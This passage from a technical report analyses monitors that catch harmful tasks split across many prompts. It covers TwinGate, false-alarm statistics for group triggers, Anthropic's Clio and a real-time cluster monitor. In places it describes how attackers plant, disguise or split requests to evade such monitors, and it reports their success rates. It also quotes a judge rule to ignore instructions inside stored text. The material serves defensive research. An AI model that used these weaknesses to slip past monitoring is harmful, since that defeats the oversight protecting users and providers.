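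A second model then judged each request together with its neighbours, because finding the neighbours doesn't show whether the aim is harmful. With one neighbour from IntentAlign-MiniLM, a mid-sized judge caught 52% of the requests from harmful tasks. With five, it caught 74%, close to the 77% it caught when the researchers gave it five requests from the same task. About 91% of its "harmful" verdicts were correct in both runs that used the encoder, though the test set had a far higher share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic.

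### How TwinGate learns to group by aim

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no judge. (Bowen Sun also led the study of unlinkable identities, which this report cites as Sun and colleagues.) It assumes that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request, and uses two encoders to compare every request with all earlier traffic.

One encoder is frozen, meaning that the team left it as they found it, and it captures ordinary similarity of meaning. The other starts from a standard language model, DeBERTaV3, and receives further training so that requests serving the same harmful aim lie close together. The training is contrastive: it shows the encoder which texts belong together and which don't, and adjusts it to pull the first kind together and push the second apart. For each harmful request, the quantity that training tries to make small is

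$$L(h)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(h,p_m)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x\neq h}\exp\big(\cos(h,x)/\tau\big)}$$

- $h$ is the embedding of the harmful request.
- $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the embeddings of its partners, the other requests in the batch that serve the same harmful aim. A batch is the set of requests that the encoder processes in one training step.
- $n$ is the number of partners.
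- $x$ runs over the embeddings of all the other requests in the batch, whether harmful or innocent.
- $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A small $\tau$ makes the closest requests count for much more than the rest.

The fraction is one partner's share of the batch's total closeness to $h$. For example, suppose a batch contains one partner, one innocent request and one request from a different harmful task, and $\tau$ is 0.5. If their cosines with $h$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the partner's share is 42% and the loss is 0.86. If training raises the partner's cosine to 0.9 and lowers the innocent request's to 0, the share rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29.

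The total loss averages $L(h)$ over the harmful requests only, which is why the team calls it asymmetric. Innocent requests appear in the denominator, which pushes them away from harmful ones, but the loss never pulls two innocent requests together. A symmetric version would also cluster the requests within each innocent project. When the team tried one, performance collapsed. IntentAlign-MiniLM does group the requests within an innocent project, and relies on its judge to clear them. In TwinGate, the robot builder's questions should ideally never form a group.

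Two parts of a harmful task may have so little in common that the encoder cannot connect them directly. The training data therefore also includes the complete harmful request, with the same label as its parts. If two parts each lie within 20 degrees of the complete request, they lie within 40 degrees of each other, a cosine of at least 0.77. The complete requests never appear in the test traffic, but removing them from training made the results substantially worse.

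When a new request arrives, TwinGate decides in two stages:

1. The frozen encoder looks for the most similar earlier request. If the similarity exceeds a first threshold, the new request counts as a repeat and receives the same verdict as the earlier one.
2. Otherwise, the trained encoder looks for the nearest earlier request by aim. If that similarity exceeds a second threshold, TwinGate refuses the new request. If not, it allows it.

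TwinGate then adds both embeddings and the verdict to its record. The second stage compares the request with allowed requests as well as refused ones, because the first request of a split task normally passes, and the next one can be matched to it only if allowed requests are included.

### How well TwinGate works

The team built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, made up of 603,842 stand-alone innocent requests, the parts of 250,625 innocent tasks, and the parts of 8,681 harmful ones. Three models that no longer refuse harmful requests split the tasks into parts. The team kept a harmful task only if the combined answers received the highest harm rating. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for setting thresholds and 10% for testing, and kept all the parts of each task in the same portion.

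TwinGate refused at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly refused fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent traffic had similar recall but flagged more than 10% of innocent requests. TwinGate can handle about 1,700 requests a second, and at that pace a false positive rate of 0.2% would mean about three wrongful refusals a second.

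The team also varied how many earlier requests had to match before TwinGate refused a new one. They kept the false positive rate below 0.2% of requests throughout.

| Matches required | Harmful tasks caught | Average position of the first refused request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

TwinGate requires three matches, so the fourth request is the earliest it can refuse on evidence from the same task, and many split tasks are barely longer than that. An image attack gives a detector thousands of near copies, so Chen and colleagues could wait for 50. A trigger for split tasks may have to act on a group of two, which leaves it little protection against coincidental matches.

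To test whether the contrastive training mattered, the team replaced the trained encoder with DeBERTaV2-XLarge, a larger model with no contrastive training of any kind. The trade-off between recall and false alarms became far worse. They conclude that raw similarity of meaning can't connect the parts of a split task, but the comparison is a little unfair because some ordinary encoders are built for comparing texts. Liao and colleagues tested four of these, and three found about 70% of the related requests, though the fourth found only 15%. The ablation shows that training for comparison matters a great deal, but not how much of the gain comes from training on aims in particular.

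A shared record creates the risk that someone could plant requests in it to make TwinGate refuse innocent people. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had an exact copy of the system and knew which innocent requests would arrive next. The attacker first sent altered versions of those requests, designed to be judged harmful so that the real ones would inherit the verdict. The false positive rate stayed at about 0.2% of requests however many the attacker planted, because the alterations that made a planted request look harmful also made it too different from the real one to count as a repeat. The result is reassuring because the test's assumptions favoured the attacker, but it covers only one form of planting.

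TwinGate also held up fairly well against attackers who tried to evade it. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it, partly because its failed attempts stayed in the record and made later ones easier to recognise. Attackers who knew the system and disguised their requests succeeded at most 18% of the time.

### Whether the test data made the job easier

The harmful tasks came from HarmBench, AdvBench, StrongReject and BeaverTails, which researchers use to test safety. The innocent split tasks came from general instruction collections: Stanford Alpaca, AlpacaEval and Magpie. The two groups therefore differ in subject as well as in aim. Part of a task about arson may mention wiring and fires, while part of an Alpaca task is more likely to be about recipes or grammar. The team also removed innocent tasks that Llama Guard flagged, which probably excluded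 many of the innocent questions on sensitive subjects that would have been hardest to distinguish from harmful ones.

An encoder could score well on such data by learning which subjects appear in safety tests. It would then be closer to a single-prompt monitor with a memory than to a detector of shared aims. The team had the same three models split both kinds of task so that writing style wouldn't reveal which were harmful. But the harmful tasks also went through an attack framework that kept only the successful splits, and this selection may have introduced other differences that an encoder could use.

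Sun and colleagues later showed how strong such traces can be. In their own dataset, every benign lookalike began with the same 162 characters, which the attackers' requests lacked. A simple classifier based on words and letters separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.9999. When the researchers deleted the shared opening, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing. The scores of several language model judges fell from above 0.97 to just over 0.5.

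TwinGate's dataset did not have that flaw, but its different sources probably did make separation easier, and TwinGate failed to distinguish attackers' requests from benign lookalikes in the later study. Training a single-prompt classifier on TwinGate's data and measuring how many of the harmful parts it catches without any record would test this directly. TwinGate did catch far more than the single-prompt filters in its own comparison, but an off-the-shelf filter such as Llama Guard had no chance to learn how the sources differ.

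### Three innocent groups

A definition of a suspicious group should also exclude groups with an ordinary explanation. Prompts from students working on the same assignment, copies of a viral prompt, and prompts from an app that wraps every user's words in the same text would each satisfy at least two of the four definitions.

| Group | Near-repetition | One template | Shared topic | Complementary parts |
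|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class with one assignment | If students paste the question | If each student gets different figures | Yes | If the assignment has several parts |
| Viral prompt | Yes | If people fill in their own details | Yes | No |
| App with one wrapper | If the wrapper is long | Yes | Usually | Only by chance |

A class of students is the hardest case for a trigger that looks for complementary parts. Suppose thirty students on a computer security course each have to write one tool that scans a network, another that tests passwords and a third that summarises the results. Their requests come from thirty accounts, serve one aim and fit together into something an intruder could use. An encoder trained on aims would correctly group them. Repetition might distinguish the class from an attacker, because the class asks for every part about thirty times, while an attacker who divides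 a task among accounts needs each part only once. But attackers retry, and a class of three would leave no such clue.

When a prompt goes viral, thousands of strangers send almost the same sentence on the same day. A detector that counts similar prompts would react more strongly to them than to most attacks. Checking whether senders adjust their prompts in response to earlier answers would help here, since people who copy a prompt from social media aren't changing it to get around refusals.

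TwinGate's first stage handles viral prompts by giving each copy the same verdict as the one before. If the first copy passes, they all pass, but a wrong refusal is repeated too. Suppose TwinGate wrongly refuses 1 innocent request in 500. If 50,000 people send unrelated requests, about 100 of them are refused. If they all send the same request, there is a 1 in 500 chance that nearly all of them are refused. The average number of refusals is the same, but refusing nearly 50,000 people would be a public incident. TwinGate's published false positive rate is weak evidence about this case, because TwinGate removed duplicates from its test data.

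A recipe app might place 200 words of instructions before whatever the user types. An encoder would produce similar representations for all its customers' prompts, so a template trigger would treat them as one enormous group. If the provider then exempts the group because it obviously comes from a recipe app, a harmful request sent through the app may be exempted along with thousands of harmless ones.

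Grouping depends partly on how much of each request the encoder processes. When Sun and colleagues ran TwinGate on their data, its encoders took in only the first 64 tokens of each request, and the lookalikes' shared opening filled 33 of them. TwinGate's trained encoder couldn't distinguish requests for the relevant operations from ordinary traffic (an AUC of 0.47). The AUC rose to 0.78 after they removed the opening, let the encoder process 512 tokens and made the search for neighbours exact. A provider could likewise remove the recipe app's wrapper before computing the embedding, so that a question about soup doesn't resemble one about poison just because both came through the same app.

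## How weak evidence adds up and what it does to false alarms

After a monitor groups prompts, it must decide whether the group is suspicious. Each prompt usually provides only weak evidence, such as a slightly raised classifier score. Under ideal conditions, using a rule from probability theory to combine the evidence from fifty prompts can reveal what no single prompt would, but those conditions rarely hold for innocent prompts that resemble each other.

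### The rule for adding evidence

Suppose a group is either a campaign ($C$) or innocent ($I$), and the monitor observes something about each prompt, $x_1$ to $x_n$. If the observations are independent given the kind of group, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(I\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(I)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid C)}{P(x_i\mid I)}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the group is a campaign. The first term on the right is that logarithm before anyone looks at the prompts, and it depends on the base rate. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how far one observation shifts the odds.

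Alan Turing measured these shifts in decibans in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper for Second World War codebreakers. Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. In one example, he starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a man died of heart failure. He then adds the evidence that the man died in bed (4.3 decibans), that his father died of heart failure (3.8) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Together these facts raise the odds to about 16 to 1. Turing points out that the addition works only if the facts are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who didn't.

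Raw suspicion scores don't add up in this way. If innocent prompts score 0.05 on average, fifty of them total 2.5 and five hundred total 25, so any fixed limit on the total will flag a large enough innocent group. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) deal with the same problem in online product ratings in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*. The distance between the observed and expected ratings is above zero even when nobody is cheating, because samples are finite. Guo, Hu and Zhang subtract the average distance that chance alone would produce, so honest activity adds nothing on average. A log-likelihood ratio does slightly better because innocent prompts lower the total on average.

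### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a weak flag fires on 30% of campaign prompts and 10% of innocent prompts on the same subject. A flagged prompt therefore triples the odds of a campaign, adding 4.8 decibans. An unflagged prompt multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, subtracting 1.1 decibans. On average, a campaign prompt adds 0.67 decibans and an innocent one subtracts 0.51.

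Since every flag has the same weight, the monitor only needs to count them. If flags are independent and each prompt has probability $p$ of a flag, the chance of at least $k$ flags among $n$ prompts is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

| Rule | Campaigns caught ($p=0.3$) | Innocent groups flagged ($p=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 flags in a group of 20 | 76% | 4.3% |
| At least 11 flags in a group of 50 | 92% | 0.94% |

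The larger group is better on both measures, which no change of threshold on a single-prompt monitor can achieve.

### Why nearly all the alarms are false

Suppose a provider sees a million groups of 50 prompts, of which 100 are campaigns. The rule of 11 flags catches about 92 campaigns and also flags about 9,400 innocent groups, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct by AI systems, uses the general formula. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

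$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

All three quantities must refer to the same unit, which here is the group. Decibans show why the result is weak. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 puts a group at −40 decibans before the monitor checks it. Exactly 11 flags in fifty prompts add only about 10 decibans, which leaves the group at about −30, or about one chance in a thousand of being a campaign.

Ignoring this starting point is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out its consequences for detecting break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 innocent record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,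 about 98% would be false. Citing studies of power station and factory operators, Axelsson argued that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Reviewers of prompt clusters would probably also lose trust if only one alarm in a hundred pointed to a real campaign.

Tests of AI safety filters often hide the problem because they contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service, corrects for this by recalculating the share of flags that would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful. Even 1% is a hundred times the base rate in the example.

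A stricter rule that requires at least 17 flags in 50 prompts seems to solve the problem. Seventeen flags provide 45 decibans of evidence, enough to outweigh the base rate. The rule catches only about 32 of the 100 campaigns, but it raises false alarms on about 4 innocent groups in the million. Roughly nine alarms in ten are therefore right, even though the flag wrongly marks about one innocent prompt in ten. This is the best statistical argument for group triggers, but it depends heavily on the flags within a group being independent.

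### Innocent prompts that get flagged together

Innocent prompts in the same cluster resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags one is likely to wrongly flag others. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that filters' false alarms often come from words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in historical or medical discussions. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts that combine text and images, wrongly flagged 18% of innocent prompts with safety-related wording, a higher rate than on two other sets of innocent prompts designed to confuse it. An encoder would tend to put prompts with such wording into the same clusters, so those clusters would get far more than their share of false flags.

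Statisticians measure this effect with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if flags in the same cluster are unrelated and 1 if a cluster's prompts are always all flagged or all passed. It inflates the variance of a cluster's average by a factor called the design effect, so $n$ prompts carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

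With $\rho=0.1$ and 50 prompts, the design effect is $1+49\times0.1=5.9$, so the group is worth about 8.5 independent prompts. Collecting more prompts hardly helps, because a thousand are worth 9.9 and no group at this correlation is worth more than 10. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters in a large group, because it makes a thousand prompts worth only about 91.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments that assign whole groups of students to a teaching method, puts most correlations of this kind between 0 and 0.20. The correlation among prompts that an encoder has grouped by similarity could easily be at the upper end of that range or above it.

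To see what correlation does to false alarms, suppose some innocent subjects attract more flags than others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) models groups of related test questions in a similar way, by giving each group its own success rate scattered around an overall average. In the example, each innocent group can have its own flag rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with an average of 10%. The share of innocent groups flagged is then:

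| Correlation between innocent flags | At least 11 flags in 50 | At least 17 flags in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94% | 0.0004% |
| 0.05 | 9.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 13.9% | 4.0% |

Innocent prompts get the same number of flags in every row, but at a correlation of 0.1 the strict rule flags about 40,000 innocent groups in a million instead of 4. The rule looked successful because the calculation treated 17 flags as 17 separate coincidences, when they could have one cause, such as a class studying explosives chemistry.

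Turing saw this danger in his own method. Three messages in a new cipher all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places. He guesses that the odds are initially about five million to one against a rule fixing those letters, and calculates that three repetitions change them to about 60 to 1 in favour. He then calls the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it assumes that the letters are either always the same or completely random. A monitor that compares campaigns only with average innocent traffic has the same flaw, because it leaves out innocent groups like the chemistry class.

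A partial remedy is to compare each group with the normal flag rate for its subject. If innocent questions about explosives chemistry are flagged 30% of the time, 15 flags in 50 prompts is normal. Guo and colleagues similarly give each product its own reference distribution, and advise against scoring products that have too little history to support one. Applied to prompts, this approach would leave new subjects without a usable comparison. A campaign could also hide more easily in a subject where many prompts are already flagged.

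### Groups found by searching

The calculations so far assume someone picked each group before looking at the traffic. In practice, a monitor searches the traffic for groups, and some will look suspicious by chance. If it tries 100 independent ways of grouping the same innocent traffic, each with a 0.94% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.9906^{100}$, or 61%. The chance is lower if the groupings overlap, but it still grows with the number tried.

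Public health investigators often face this problem with suspected cancer clusters. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations of suspected local clusters, covering 567 cancer concerns. Investigators confirmed higher rates for 72 of the concerns and linked three to a suspected exposure. Only one investigation found a clear cause. Part of the difficulty is that people often notice the cases first and then decide which neighbourhood to count.

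Clustering algorithms do the same thing automatically. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, ran one on simulated data that had no real groups. It still divided the points into clusters, and a standard test then found significant differences between them far too often. Finding the clusters in half the data and testing them on the other half didn't fix this, because the points in the second half still had to be assigned to clusters by their positions. Gao and colleagues instead calculate how large a difference chance would produce in data that the algorithm would divide into those same clusters.

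A provider can more simply run the whole procedure, including the search, on innocent traffic and count the alarms. The false alarm rates measured for TwinGate and for Brown and colleagues' monitor include the effect of the search in this way. But such a rate applies only to a record of earlier prompts of about the same size. Hooda and colleagues, in their theory of image detectors, define the false positive rate as the chance that two natural images match. Suppose the equivalent chance for two innocent prompts is one in a billion, and the monitor flags a prompt if it matches anything in its record. With a million earlier prompts, it flags 0.1% of innocent prompts. With a hundred million, it flags about 9.5%. A detector can therefore pass a laboratory test and then become unusable as its record grows, unless the provider tightens the threshold or deletes old entries.

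### Innocent prompts in a campaign's cluster

Real clusters usually mix a campaign's prompts with prompts from innocent people. If only 25 of the 50 prompts in a cluster come from the campaign, the expected number of flags falls from 15 to 10, and the rule of 11 flags catches the campaign 42% of the time instead of 92%. If only ten come from the campaign, the rule catches it 8% of the time.

Brown and colleagues limit this dilution by adding up only the highest scores in a cluster and requiring a minimum number of earlier contexts above a set score. Innocent prompts with low scores then don't cancel the evidence, but they also don't help clear a cluster that is innocent. A large innocent cluster therefore tends to look more suspicious than a small one, as busy accounts do in the account buffer. The threshold should depend on cluster size, or at least be set using tests on clusters of realistic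 sizes.

A tighter similarity threshold would keep more unrelated prompts out of the group, but it could also split the campaign into groups too small to reach 11 flags.

### Converting between error rates

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts single prompts or groups of prompts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent prompts, the limit that Sun, Li and colleagues set for TwinGate. The share of groups of innocent prompts with at least one wrong flag depends on how many prompts each group contains and whether the flags occur together. If the flags are independent, the share is $1-0.998^n$ for groups of $n$ prompts.

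| Innocent unit | Prompts | Share affected if flags are independent | Share affected if a unit's prompts are all flagged or all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Conversation | 10 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Cluster | 50 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Account over several months | 500 | 63% | 0.2% |

So TwinGate's false-alarm rate of 0.2% of requests may be no better than the 1.47% of conversations in one of Brown and colleagues' tests. If flags are independent, the two rates are equivalent for conversations of about seven prompts, and TwinGate's is worse for longer ones. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which a few accounts, perhaps including a toxicologist's, have every request refused and the rest see no wrong refusals.

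*Let Them Steal* (2026), which tests a trap for people who copy a model by questioning it, warns that error rates per query can understate the risk to heavy users. It therefore reports a simulation of 500 innocent sessions of 50 queries each. At one threshold, 4.2% of sessions set off the trap, and a stricter threshold cut this to 1.3%. If each query set off the trap independently of the others, a rate below 0.1% per query would produce the 4.2%.

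Rates per cluster can mislead even more because clusters vary in size. If there are 999 innocent clusters of 10 prompts and one innocent cluster of 10,000, perhaps copies of a viral prompt, a monitor that flags only the large cluster has a false positive rate of 0.1% of clusters but 50% of prompts. Even when clusters are equal in size, the rate per cluster can understate the risk to one person, whose prompts may fall into many clusters. Someone with prompts in 30 independent clusters, each with a 0.94% chance of a false alarm, has about a 25% chance of being in at least one flagged cluster.

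To convert a published rate, a reader therefore needs to know how many prompts each unit contains and how strongly the errors occur together.

### When a group trigger gives fewer false alarms

The million groups in the example contain 50 million prompts, nearly all innocent. The table shows how many innocent prompts three policies refuse. The first is a single-prompt monitor that refuses every flagged prompt. The other two are group triggers that act only when at least 11 of a group's 50 prompts are flagged. One then refuses only the flagged prompts in that group, and the other refuses the whole group.

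| Rule | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged prompt | 5.0 million | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |
| Refuse flagged prompts in suspicious groups | 0.1 million | 1.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Refuse all prompts in suspicious groups | 0.5 million | 4.9 million | 6.9 million |

A trigger that refuses only flagged prompts in suspicious groups cannot refuse more innocent prompts than a monitor that refuses every flagged prompt, because it acts on a subset of the same flags. A trigger that refuses whole groups also refuses unflagged prompts. In this example, it refuses fewer innocent prompts than the single-prompt monitor only when the correlation is below about 0.05.

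The comparison also assumes that the provider replaces the single-prompt rule with the group rule. If it keeps refusing everything the single-prompt monitor refuses and adds a group trigger to catch more campaigns, false alarms can only stay the same or rise. A group trigger reduces false alarms when the provider waits to act on weak flags until other prompts support them. If a request is plainly harmful by itself, waiting would only give the attacker an answer.

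## How a cluster trigger works, from prompt to review

A provider that wants to judge prompts together must choose when to group them. It can cluster stored traffic periodically, which shows analysts broad patterns but comes too late to stop an answer. Anthropic's Clio is a well-documented example. The provider can also compare each request with earlier ones before the model replies, which leaves little time for the comparison but can stop an answer. The stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues works in real time.

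### Clustering stored conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Clio takes a sample of conversations and processes it in four steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done.
2. An encoder turns the answers to one of these questions into embeddings, and an algorithm called k-means sorts them into clusters. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
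3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can explore as a map or a tree.

The encoder processes a description of the conversation rather than the conversation itself, so similarity depends on the question the description answers. That question can ask about the topic or the user's prompting style, and conversations are grouped accordingly. The description can also leave out an app's long wrapper, which can dominate an ordinary embedding.

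Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations vary continuously instead of falling into natural groups, so the analyst has to choose the number of clusters. Still, when reviewers checked 5,904 assignments, an average of only 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly didn't belong there. Clio also put 94% of about 19,500 synthetic conversations with known topics under the right heading, and 84% of a similar set about harmful topics.

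The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for reading and describing them. At those prices, a service with a million conversations a day could cluster all of them for about $490 a day.

### Privacy measures that would hide misuse

Cluster summaries could expose the people whose conversations they cover, so Clio instructs the models that describe conversations and summarise clusters to leave out private details. Clio also drops clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any remaining summary that contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic's automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries.

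When Anthropic looks for misuse, it turns off two of these protections, the minimum number of accounts per cluster and the final check. The minimum keeps one person's private information out of the results, but it would also hide one person running a scam. A few authorised employees can trace the results of these safety runs back to individual accounts.

### What Anthropic found with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of coordinated misuse. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, dates this discovery to late September. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the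 third, accounts were reselling access to Claude.

The keyword case is the best evidence for judging prompts together. Each role-play conversation broke the rules on its own, although Anthropic says it removed the accounts because they were coordinated. In the resale case, the volume of traffic seems to have mattered as much as its content. Comparing prompts by meaning still helped, because several of these operations used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

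Staff reviewed the suspicious clusters before Anthropic removed any accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say the company takes no automatic action based on Clio alone, because innocent users could be in a bad cluster. They also say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They assume clusters of 100 conversations in their cost estimate, so half a dozen conversations from a careful campaign could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary cluster on the same subject.

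Clio also showed where Anthropic's other classifiers made mistakes. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged with the average level of concern that Claude assigned. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifiers often wrongly flagged groups of similar conversations, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions about security or networking, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. The programming questions are a particular problem for a monitor that looks for cyberattacks, because much of what it checks would be on that subject.

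### What has followed Clio

Anthropic has since tried other ways to combine evidence. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method for monitoring Claude when it operates a computer. A model summarises separate interactions and then summarises those summaries. The researchers call this early research.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. When the tool finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team.

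Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns those researchers that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". One cause is that the model's instructions favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour. Another is that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. A model that judges suspicious groups of prompts could make the same mistake if it is instructed to identify the harm being planned.

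Grouping many people's conversations also creates a privacy risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats mixed with real public ones. By planting their own chats, they got the cluster summaries to reveal a target's illness in up to 65% of cases. When they claimed to have found the illness, they were nearly always right. The attack worked on fewer targets when the copy analysed 100,000 chats.

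Anthropic considers such planting impractical because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large amount of traffic. An outside audit by Imperial College London failed to identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test this kind of attack, and that outside researchers or people they know could learn a study's design in advance. Sampling protects a real-time monitor less, because the monitor processes every request. But it doesn't need to publish summaries, so planted text is more likely to affect a verdict than to expose a secret.

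Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the 30-day retention rule for the company's most capable models partly with the example of an attacker who rewords one prompt hundreds of times to find a version that gets through. Only approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and a log they cannot alter records every access. The Stack reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

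Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic gives no argument for 30 days in particular. The length matters because a trigger can only combine requests that are in the record at the same time. A longer window would catch slower campaigns, but would also keep more private data and make innocent requests more likely to match something.

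### Sorting each request as it arrives

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor to catch attacks that aren't visible in any single agent session. In their tests, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all split tasks when the pieces stayed within one conversation, at modest false positive rates. It caught only about a fifth when the pieces were spread across separate conversations.

Their system takes each request through the following steps:

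1. A standard monitor reads the request and its context and assigns a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the same text into an embedding, $e_t$.
3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre of every existing cluster and finds the closest.
4. If even the closest centre is not similar enough, the system opens a new cluster with $e_t$ as its centre. Otherwise it adds the request to the closest cluster and updates the centre.
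5. It stores the request and its score in the cluster's buffer, leaving out duplicates.
6. If the request or the cluster meets a condition for review, the system sends the evidence to a judge, which allows or refuses the request. Otherwise the system allows the request immediately.

The comparison in the third step is

$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{1\le j\le M_t}\; e_t\cdot c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, $M_t$ is the current number of clusters, and $j^{*}$ is the cluster with the highest dot product. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity.

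A common way to update a cluster's centre is to keep a running average. If nine requests have produced the centre $c$, a tenth with embedding $e$ moves it to $(9c+e)/10$. One unusual request therefore barely moves the centre of a large cluster, but it can move the centre of a new one a good deal. Brown and colleagues also merge clusters that repeatedly receive the same contexts.

Most of their experiments used a general-purpose encoder from Voyage AI that was not trained to group requests by goal. They hypothesize that the pieces of an attack share subtle features that come from its goal.

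### When a cluster goes to the judge

A single request can trigger a review if its score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. The cluster trigger works on weaker evidence. It adds up the $k$ highest scores among earlier requests and also requires each of them to exceed a minimum:

$$s_1+s_2+\dots+s_k>\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_k>m$$

Here $s_1$ is the highest score, $s_k$ is the $k$th highest, $\theta$ is the threshold for the total and $m$ is the minimum. Suppose $k$ is 3, $\theta$ is 1.1 and $m$ is 0.3. Scores of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 1.15 but don't trigger a review, because two are below the minimum. Scores of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35 trigger one, because they add up to 1.2 and all three are above the minimum. The minimum stops one suspicious request from triggering a review of its whole cluster. Brown and colleagues set their thresholds using data they kept out of the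 final tests.

The judge receives a summary of the cluster and the most suspicious stored requests, each with its score, a session number and an excerpt. Under its instructions, the judge should check whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and give repetition within one session less weight than separate sessions that fit together into an attack. It should treat the scores as hints and should not refuse a request merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or security competitions. It should also ignore any instructions inside the stored text, which an attacker may have written.

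The emphasis on separate sessions makes sense for distributed attacks, but it could make a developer with ten sessions open look suspicious. The stored entries include session numbers but not account names, so the judge may not be able to tell whether ten sessions belong to one person or ten. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for both the initial scores and the final judgement. A stronger judge might do better, as one did in the earlier experiment with account buffers.

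### Six requests in the system

The following requests and numbers are invented. A request joins a cluster if its similarity to the cluster's centre is at least 0.70. A request that scores 0.8 or more triggers a review by itself. The cluster trigger uses the settings from the example above.

| Request | Account | Suspicion score | Similarity to closest centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise a list of computers on an office network | A | 0.35 | No clusters yet | Opens cluster 1 |
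| 2. Adapt a soup recipe for twelve people | B | 0.01 | 0.12 | Opens cluster 2 |
| 3. Write a script that reports which logins still work | C | 0.45 | 0.78 | Joins cluster 1 |
| 4. Explain why a network script keeps timing out | D | 0.10 | 0.74 | Joins cluster 1 |
| 5. Schedule a nightly copy of some folders to another server | E | 0.40 | 0.72 | Joins cluster 1 |
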